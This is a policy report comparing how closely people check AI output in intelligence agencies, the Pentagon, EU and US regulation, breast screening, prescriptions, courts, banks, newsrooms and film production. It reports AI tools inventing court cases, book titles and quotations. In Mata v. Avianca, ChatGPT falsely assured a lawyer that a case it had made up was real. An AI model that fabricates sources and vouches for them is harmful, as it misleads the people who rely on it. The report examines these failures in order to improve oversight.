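No agency could check every translated message as carefully as a warning of war. A US Department of Homeland Security directive, which also covers the department's intelligence offices, bases its rules on the consequences of a decision. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes the September 2026 version, which bars staff from arresting or searching anyone, imposing a civil penalty or denying a benefit solely on the basis of AI output. The directive treats translation and transcription as support, so using them does not count as relying on AI alone.

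This is sensible for most messages, but a translation can decide a case. If software mistranslates a suspect's message and an officer orders an arrest after reading it, she has used her own judgement, as the rule requires, but on the basis of a sentence the suspect never wrote. The check should therefore become stricter once someone relies on the translation. A reasonable division would look like this:

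| Use of AI | What an error can do | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Search and sorting | Hide an important item | Sample the rejected items |
| Translation | Change what a source said | Sample routine work; have a linguist check any passage that supports a conclusion |
| Assessment | Mislead the people who decide | Compare with the sources, have colleagues challenge it, and require approval before release |
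| Naming a suspect | Expose an innocent person to surveillance or arrest | Examine the original evidence before anyone acts |

Naming a suspect needs the strictest check because the person may never learn of the accusation or have a chance to correct it. Under Directive 203, analysts should include personal information only where it serves a specific analytic purpose, and agencies should have procedures for preventing, finding and correcting errors in it.

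### What the agencies say they do

Very little of the agencies' actual practice is public. Most of what is known comes from speeches by their leaders, who have reasons to present it favourably.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans for AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic software. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that they would flag trends, help draft key judgements (an assessment's main conclusions) and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said the AI would not do analysts' thinking for them, but an analyst who starts from a machine's draft of the key judgements has already had some of it done. Comparing drafts with the standards is a better use of AI when the fault is formal, such as putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. It is a weaker check on substance, particularly if the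 same model wrote the draft.

Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement. That description leaves open whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out, and who received it. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, Ellis stressed that people would continue to make the important decisions. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, which would probably move many of them from in the loop to on the loop. In June, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe, said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, but that good intelligence would always require good judgement (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon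 web services summit*, 2026).

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and makes maps, distributes some products that no person has checked. It marks them "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product or both. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director at the time, wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. The label discloses the machine's role but leaves part of the checking to readers, who may have neither the time nor the expertise to examine an image. Whitworth said that a person may need to double-check output used for targeting, warning and safe navigation.

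NGA does not check everything because there is too much material. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that AI helped the agency sift millions of detections a day. Spending five seconds on each of one million detections would fill 174 eight-hour shifts. NGA therefore also checks the models themselves. By May 2025, it had begun to accredit them against common standards and had approved two. Accreditation may reveal that a model often mistakes buses for missile launchers, but it cannot show whether a particular detection is right.

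British practice is even harder to assess. Semafor reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but does not describe how its staff check the results. The American statements do not give the share of outputs that staff check, the time they spend on each or how often they reject one. Outsiders can therefore compare what the agencies promise, but not how strictly they check AI outputs.

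### The Pentagon's classification pilot

AI may also help decide who is allowed to read a document. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated security classification, to begin within six months. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the trial will use an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, the first rulings that a piece of information is secret. Until now, only specially designated officials could make these decisions.

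The published details do not show what human check the pilot keeps. A "reference" could be a database of rulings made by officials that helps staff apply them, or a system that makes rulings itself. The memo calls ACME a set of "artificial intelligence-aided tools", which fits the first reading better but does not guarantee that an official approves each decision.

An earlier presentation on declassification by ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the Pentagon, was firmer, insisting that the work must remain "inherently human-centric", with technology assisting the reviewer (ARLIS, 2024). Nothing published shows that the pilot adopts this principle.

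The Pentagon has good reasons to want help. An Air Force notice described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. At a minute per page and 2,000 hours a year, one reviewer would need almost 1,200 years to clear it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce errors and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. But he asked whether anyone would notice if the system released a real secret by mistake.

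Wallin also pointed out that an adversary can combine several harmless documents to work out something secret. A reviewer checking page by page would miss this, and faster declassification would increase the risk. The pilot would therefore need someone to examine what has already been released on the same subject, as well as a sample of individual decisions. Officials can later declassify a document they wrongly kept secret, but they cannot undo a mistaken release. This is a reason to require approval before release and use lighter checks when the system proposes keeping something secret, although excessive secrecy also does harm when allies lack information they need.

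### The missing governance policy

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. The White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. A week after signing NSPM-11, Trump ordered the committee's re-establishment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). No new policy was publicly known by early December 2026. One may exist outside public view, and the White House had also ordered a classified annex by 3 September.

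Under NSPM-11, the policy should match the government's rules for other AI systems as far as appropriate. Homeland Security cites those rules in requiring human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. If intelligence agencies adopted the same test, using AI to name a suspect would probably require oversight, but using it for routine translation might not.

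In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects to the change. The framework issued with the Biden memorandum prohibited some uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC says NSPM-11 contains no such framework and barely explains how agencies should protect rights. It also criticises NSPM-11's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also extend to noncitizens in the United States.

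The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls civil liberties "non-negotiable" and says commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting them. It also says the Biden memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Naming who is responsible is useful, but it does not tell an analyst what to check before she names a suspect. Accountability also depends on someone discovering an error, which is difficult when the programme is secret. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, which was already illegal, and gives people no right to sue over a breach.

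More detailed rules would help only if agencies could not easily set them aside. Homeland Security's directive still bans improper large-scale surveillance with AI, but the department's chief AI officer can now waive any of its requirements, including the bans, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the officer can grant waivers with no expiry date, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without notifying Congress or the public.

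## How strictly do hospitals, courts, banks and public agencies supervise AI?

Civilian institutions often use AI on people who can object. A patient can sue a hospital, a party who loses in court can appeal, and a refused borrower can usually demand reasons. Outsiders therefore learn more about AI oversight in these institutions than in intelligence agencies, and lawmakers have written more detailed rules for civilian uses.

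### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its most demanding oversight rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, essential services, policing, migration and the administration of justice. The others are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets the Act's rule on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as it has stood since July 2026. Suppose a city buys a system that recommends whether to grant housing benefit. The supplier must design it so that a caseworker can oversee it effectively while it is in use. She must be able to understand its limits (for example, that it does poorly with self-employed applicants), notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of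 automation bias. She must also be able to ignore or reverse any recommendation, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not specify how often the caseworker must use these abilities, what share of recommendations she must read, how long she should spend on each or whether she must finish before the applicant gets an answer. The supplier must give her these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", through measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Depending on these factors, the city might comply with a human in the loop or on the loop.

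The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's strictest check may therefore be missing where people need it most, since a wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation.

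Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on AI liability, stresses that Article 14 requires a person to have the power to override the system, not just be present. The Commission took a similar view in draft guidelines, under which a supplier cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

This power is hard to prove. An inspector can see that the city appointed an overseer and trained her, but not whether she would notice a wrong recommendation. Bauer cites an experiment in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. He runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his point about evidence is sound.

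The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for AI used for the sensitive purposes, such as the city's benefit system, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as software in a medical device.

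The preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies and procedures for assessing systems, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Standards matter a great deal for Article 14, because a supplier cannot easily test software against a word like "effectively". The people whom these systems assess in the meantime bear the consequences of the delay.

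The amending law also weakened a duty already in force, which required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now only have to take measures that support this. The change should matter less for high-risk systems, because the Act separately requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. However, that requirement also doesn't apply until the new dates.

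Other laws fill part of the gap. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. EU countries also had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which make it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm when the product's complexity would otherwise make this excessively difficult. Bauer expects that until late 2027, if anything makes human oversight real, it will be contracts between suppliers and their customers. A city could use its contract to demand evidence that caseworkers can catch errors, but applicants have no part in negotiating it.

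### What American agencies have to do

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 that covers both companies and government. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It gave them a year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI, the same "principal basis" category that Homeland Security's directive uses. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it diagnoses patients, identifies criminal suspects or determines who receives federal benefits. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

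Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of this category. But an agency can argue that an official relies mainly on other evidence, so the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision. If the use is on OMB's list of presumed cases, the agency must put that argument in writing.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, review it periodically, train its operators and let people harmed by a decision appeal to a human where appropriate.

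The clause on human oversight requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Like Article 14, it does not specify what share of outputs officials must check. OMB accepts that prior approval would be impracticable for an automatic safety device that has to act at once. Air defences are allowed to fire by themselves for similar reasons.

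An agency that misses these requirements must safely stop using the system unless its own chief AI officer waives them. To do so, the officer must find that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small pilot projects are also exempt under certain conditions, although they must follow the safeguards where practicable.

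The AI risk management deadline for US federal agencies passed on 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields in its public inventory for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that assist with colonoscopies and breast exams. It had withdrawn four others from use or moved them back to an earlier stage.

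Other answers were less complete. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updates. FedScoop had earlier reported that Homeland Security had created a framework for managing AI risks, as it had pledged, but the department had not publicly explained how it applied the framework. Its high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them through biometric matching.

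Some agencies reclassified AI tools as not high-impact, which removed them from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two of Microsoft's Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. The Copilot decision may well be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency that decides for itself whether the rules apply has an incentive to decide that they don't, and outsiders can't judge the decision without knowing how staff use the tool.

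Some agencies published their inventories very late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first until March 2026, and that officials could not determine why earlier ones had not appeared. Even a complete inventory mainly shows that an agency has done its paperwork. The entries for the 90 Veterans Affairs systems can show that the department has trained its operators, but not how many outputs a doctor reads or how often she disagrees with them.

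### One radiologist or two?

Breast screening offers much better evidence on how many people should examine an output, because researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women to different amounts of human checking. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there (double reading). Most of the women are healthy, so most second readings only confirm that there is nothing to find.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), run by Lund University, used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post. The trial randomised 105,934 women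 aged 40 to 74, half to this method and half to ordinary double reading without AI.

At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review article, reports that about 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to a single reader. For 1,000 women, double reading takes 2,000 readings, while reading with AI takes about 1,100: one each for 900 women and two each for the 100 with the highest scores. That would be 45% fewer readings, and the trial measured a 44% reduction.

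The researchers published their results in three stages:

| Stage | Measure | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 80,033 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| | Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| | False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| All women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Follow-up | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
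| | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first analysis was a safety check. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference in detection was not yet statistically significant, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. The difference became clear once the analysis included all the women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, gives the increase in detection as 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

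The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. It did so because finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93 in groups of about 53,000.

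The trial showed, as it aimed to, that the new method was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin. Several headlines announced that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%, but that reduction was not statistically significant, as an expert panel points out in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The difference was 11 women, which could easily be due to chance. Meeting the set margin may be enough for a hospital short of radiologists, because the new method needs far fewer readings.

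The improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was statistically significant. But the AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to show which explanation is right.

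MASAI removed the second reader and gave the remaining radiologist AI support at the same time, so it cannot show that a second reader is useless. That support included marks on suspicious areas, which radiologists in the control group did not have. Removing the second reader without it might have led to more missed cancers. The result also comes from one AI product in one country's screening programme.

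Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared even lighter human involvement. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results counted as non-inferior. However, radiologists read the same mammograms, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The trial measured what the AI could detect, but not what would happen if a hospital used it without radiologists reading the mammograms too.

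A hospital that adopts MASAI's method also has to check the scores. If a new scanner changes the images slightly, cancers that used to score 10 might score 8 and no longer get a second reading, without anyone noticing. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a safety officer monitors the AI for such drift. Double-reading a random sample of the low-scoring mammograms would serve the same purpose but would use up some of the time saved.

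### Prescription renewals in Utah

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still made a judgement before every result. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is designed to relax oversight further, in stages. Physicians review an initial batch of renewals before release and review later ones only afterwards.

Renewals are a sensible place to try this because the patient already takes the drug and a doctor has judged it suitable. The AI mostly has to detect changes, such as a new medicine that interacts with the old one, a pregnancy or failing kidneys. But once physicians review renewals only after they are issued, a patient may take the pills before a physician sees the mistake. A late review can still stop the next dose, which helps with harm that builds up slowly but does little for a sudden reaction.

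The size of the initial batch limits how low an error rate it can establish. If physicians reviewed 300 renewals and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 1%. At 20,000 renewals a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 200 serious errors. Physicians would need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

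The batch must also resemble the cases that follow it. A good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners, where a small mistake can cause a dangerous bleed. A software update can make the earlier record less relevant too. It would be sensible to start a new batch for each type of drug and after each major update, and to return to prior approval if later reviews find too many errors.

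### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts rely on a named person to check what AI writes. Under Rule 11 in American federal courts, lawyers and people representing themselves who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule is decades older than ChatGPT and applies no matter who or what wrote the draft.

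In a 2024 formal opinion, the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, said that lawyers need to verify the output of generative AI independently, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A list of ideas for a cross-examination may need little checking, but for a court filing, the lawyer has to confirm that each cited case exists, supports the argument, is quoted accurately and has not been overturned by a later court.

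The best-known failure is Mata v. Avianca. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it produced several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases it cited.

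Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find some of the decisions. When the judge ordered LoDuca to supply copies, he and Schwartz submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had checked whether one of the cases was real by asking ChatGPT, the same system that had invented it, and it answered that the case was real.

In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper. He faulted the lawyers mainly for abandoning their responsibilities and then standing by the fake cases after the court and their opponents had questioned them.

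By the measures used here, the rule in this case was very strict. It covered the whole filing, applied before submission and gave LoDuca full authority to reject anything in it. But his review lacked depth, because he trusted Schwartz, who trusted the AI. An opponent with a strong reason to look caught the error. This adversarial check gives courts an advantage over hospitals, where nobody is paid to prove the radiologist wrong, but it works less well if the other side cannot afford a lawyer.

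Courts continued to receive filings with AI-invented material after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, and it had reached several hundred cases by late 2025. Many of them involve people without a lawyer. The count does not measure how often lawyers fail to check, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and the far larger number of filings that were in order.

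Judges' offices can make the same mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors and later explained that their staff had used AI on the drafts. The orders had gone out before the usual review was complete. No opposing party checks an order before a judge issues it, so a court's internal review matters more than a law firm's. The AI Act is also stricter about AI used by judges than by lawyers, since its high-risk category for justice covers tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a client's filing.

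### Why banks check the model

A bank could not require a person to check every automated decision, as courts do for filings. Checking a million card payments a day for 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and it would delay customers at the till. Banks send some decisions to staff, such as borderline loan applications and suspicious payments. For the rest, they mainly rely on validation, in which specialists who did not build the model test whether it is fit for its purpose.

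American banks were validating their models long before generative AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on how to do it. Validators examine a model's design, including its data and assumptions, monitor whether it still works as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators also expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

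The guidance called this principle "effective challenge". The people who test a model must have the skill to find its weaknesses and enough influence to have it changed, and they must not be rewarded for approving it. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time would fail the last condition, however skilled she was. The Polish job advisers described earlier lacked influence because their managers discouraged overrides.

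Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal errors that no loan officer would see. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers, or 300 people, will default, and 390 do. Chance alone would rarely move the number by more than about 35, so validators know that something is wrong. An officer who handled 500 of these loans would see 19 or 20 defaults instead of the expected 15, which could easily be bad luck. The validators still have to find out whether the model is at fault or a recession has hurt borrowers everywhere.

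Having loan officers approve each decision could even make lending worse. Officers who override the score whenever an applicant makes a good impression may favour people who resemble them. Validation applies the same test to everyone, and validators can check whether the model treats some groups unfairly.

Its main weakness is that the bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether rejected applicants would have. A model that wrongly rejects reliable people can therefore look accurate for years. Validators can partly address this if the bank approves a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and tracks whether they repay, though it will lose money on some of them. American law also gives applicants some protection by requiring lenders to tell them the specific reasons for a refusal. If the reason is a debt the applicant has already paid off, she can point out the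 error.

Generative AI fits this system less well. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability of default. A chatbot that explains mortgage terms produces text, and there may be no later event that shows whether its answer was right. Its supplier may also update it after the bank has finished testing. Validators can give it a fixed set of questions before launch and after each update, but customers will ask things that nobody tested. A bank would therefore do well to review a sample of real conversations too, and to require approval before sending letters that commit it to something.

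### The four fields compared

The table gives one typical use of AI for each field. The hospital entries describe the AI group in MASAI, and the entries for courts, banks and public agencies describe what rules or guidance call for, which staff do not always follow.

| Measure | Hospitals: mammograms in MASAI | Courts: a lawyer's filing | Banks: a credit model | US agencies: high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
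| Share checked | 100% by one radiologist, about 10% by two | The whole filing | The model as a whole; usually few single decisions | Every high-impact system; no fixed share of outputs |
| Depth | Specialist reads the image with AI marks and a risk score | Lawyer checks each cited case at its source | Independent specialists test design, data and results | Testing, impact assessment and independent review; trained operators |
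| Timing | Before the woman gets her result | Before filing; the opponent and the judge can check afterwards | Before launch, then regularly during use | Before launch, then periodically; appeals after a decision |
| Authority | Radiologists decide whether to recall the woman | Lawyer can reject any text; the court can impose sanctions | Validators can press for changes or limits on use | Agency must stop a non-compliant system unless it grants a waiver |

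## How do newsrooms, studios and marketing teams supervise AI?

What counts as an error in creative work depends on the trade, whereas a lawyer checking a filing can confirm whether each cited case exists. A newspaper editor mainly needs to know whether a story is true. A film studio may invent things, but it must own the rights to the result and have consent from the actors whose faces and voices it uses. Advertisers must avoid false claims too, and they worry about whether an advert suits the brand and whether the public will find it tasteless.

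A news reporter who passed off an AI-generated picture of a crowd fleeing a flood as a photograph could lose her job. A studio can use the same picture as an ordinary visual effect in a disaster film, once it has made sure that it can own the picture and that none of the faces belongs to a real actor. In an insurance advert, the hardest question may be whether the picture is in poor taste.

### Verifying and shaping

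People in newsrooms, studios and marketing teams supervise AI by verifying its output against outside sources, such as a court record, a contract or an interview recording. They also shape the output through repeated drafts until they are satisfied.

Suppose a designer makes a festival poster with an image generator. She rejects thirty versions, asks for a darker sky, paints over a badly drawn hand and moves the title. She is involved throughout but never formally approves anything, and her employer's records may contain only the finished file.

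Shaping does well on three of the four measures of strictness, because the designer sees every version, sees it before anyone else does, and can reject it. It does poorly on the fourth, depth, because people who rework a text mostly attend to what they are trying to improve, which is usually how it reads. A journalist may rewrite the opening of an AI-drafted story five times and never check the date in the third paragraph. She also becomes less independent, because by the fifth draft the story feels like her own. Researchers have tested in experiments whether shaping improves creative work, but that is a separate question from whether it catches mistakes.

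A finished article does not show which sentences a reporter wrote, which she corrected and which she left as the AI wrote them, so outsiders have less to inspect than they would with an approval log, where an auditor can count the rejections. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use as they write. These records would help newspapers tell readers what the AI did and help editors decide where to look for errors.

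### A ban and a permission

Russell and colleagues looked for the public AI policies of 200 newspapers. *The Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper at the University of Michigan, bans generative AI for producing text, images or sound "in all circumstances", and its editors can fire staff who use it. Twelve papers allow AI, including PennLive in Pennsylvania and the *Amsterdam News* in New York. One of their policies requires journalists to verify AI-generated material before using it in their reporting. Journalists must also tell readers about the AI and its limitations if the paper approves AI-assisted content for publication.

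The permissive policy involves more oversight than the ban because it calls for verification, approval and disclosure, although it doesn't specify who verifies or how thoroughly. A ban makes these steps unnecessary only if everyone obeys it. If a reporter secretly uses a chatbot, an editor who trusts the ban may read the story less sceptically than one who knows a machine drafted it.

The researchers found no public AI rule at 186 of the 200 newspapers, though some of these may have internal policies. The 200 do not represent newspapers in general, because all of them had published an article that a detector flagged for AI use. That includes the two newspapers that ban AI, but one flag does not prove that a staff member broke the rule. The detector may have been wrong, or the text may have come from a guest writer or a press release.

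### AI text in American newspapers

Researchers used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% altogether.

Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the study, also developed Pangram, so they have an interest in its reputation. But a separate evaluation found that it wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, about 150 of the 17,059 articles it flagged would be false alarms. The researchers also ran 1,000 of the articles through a rival detector, GPTZero, which gave the same label to 98% of those Pangram had labelled "human" but only 78% of those it had labelled "AI". They attribute the gap to how the two programs treat mixed texts.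 The total is therefore fairly reliable as a rough figure, but less so as an exact one.

The share of AI text is by itself a poor measure of oversight. An editor may have checked an AI-written weather report against the forecast, while the detector would not flag a false claim that a reporter took from a chatbot and put in her own words. Mixed articles are especially hard to interpret, because the label covers both a reporter's own prose polished by AI and an AI draft to which a reporter added two sentences.

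The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, one from each newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Like the NGA's label on unchecked satellite analysis, a disclosure warns readers to be careful but does not correct anything.

Published errors are better evidence about checking, because they show what the newspapers' checks, if any, missed. The researchers examined 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 it had classified as human. They found at least one made-up or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and in 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

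AI may not explain the whole gap. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. Small papers often have few editors, so their human-written articles may contain more errors too. A fairer comparison would match AI and human articles from the same papers on the same subjects. Even so, an eight-to-one difference is hard to reconcile with a rule that journalists verify AI material before using it.

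Language may also make oversight harder, because an editor who cannot read Spanish cannot verify a Spanish article. Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, compared with 8% of English ones. The researchers suspect that local bilingual outlets rely more on automatic translation.

Large newspapers have more trouble supervising AI use by outside contributors than by their own reporters. In the summer of 2025, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the opinion writers whose work was flagged were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. Regular columnists hardly ever had a piece flagged. An editor who works with a columnist every week knows how she writes and can ask about her sources, whereas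 a senator's article may arrive finished. Russell and colleagues propose that guest writers state how they used AI when they submit an article.

### The summer reading list

The best-known newspaper failure of 2025 also began with outside material. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI to help compile a list of summer books for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. Ten of the 15 books on the list did not exist. It credited most of the invented books to well-known novelists. For example, it presented *Tidewater Dreams* as a new book by Isabel Allende.

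Buscaglia later admitted that he had not looked the books up. King Features included his list in a summer supplement, which the *Chicago Sun-Times* bought and printed on 18 May. The paper's newsroom did not review the supplement because its staff assumed that King Features had edited the contents. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also published it. Two days after the list appeared in Chicago, readers pointed out on social media that they could not find the books.

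Nobody had checked whether the books existed, which would have taken 15 minutes at a minute per title. The writer, the syndicate and the newspaper could each have done it, but the syndicate relied on the writer and the newspaper relied on the syndicate. The fake cases in the Avianca filing got through because of similar reliance on others' work, but a newspaper has no opposing lawyers to catch such errors, and its readers see a supplement only after it is printed.

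King Features, which had a policy against using AI to create content, stopped working with Buscaglia afterwards. The policy failed because it did not require an editor to check writers' work. An editor who looked up the titles would have caught the false ones, whether AI had invented them or a writer had misremembered them.

### What Netflix wants to know in advance

Netflix issued guidance on generative AI in August 2025 for the companies that make its programmes, and Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025) describes how it works. Producers must declare any use they intend and test it against five conditions:

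- The output does not copy protected material.
- The tool does not store the production's data or learn from it.
- The tool runs in a secure company environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and stays out of the finished programme.
- AI does not replace or create actors' performances, or other work that a union contract covers, without consent.

A producer who can confirm all five may only have to tell Netflix about the plan. One who answers "no" or "unsure" to any must ask first and may need written approval, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. Some uses always need approval, according to TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* and the trade magazine Broadcast.

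| Planned use of AI | What the producer must do |
|---|---|
| Mood boards and reference images | Tell Netflix |
| Anything that appears on screen, even in the background | Raise it early and ask for guidance |
| Main characters, key visual elements or settings central to the story | Get written approval |
| Entering an unreleased script or details of the cast into a tool | Get written approval |
| A digital copy of an actor's voice or likeness | Get the actor's documented consent and follow union rules |
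| A fake news report that viewers could take for a real one | Avoid it |

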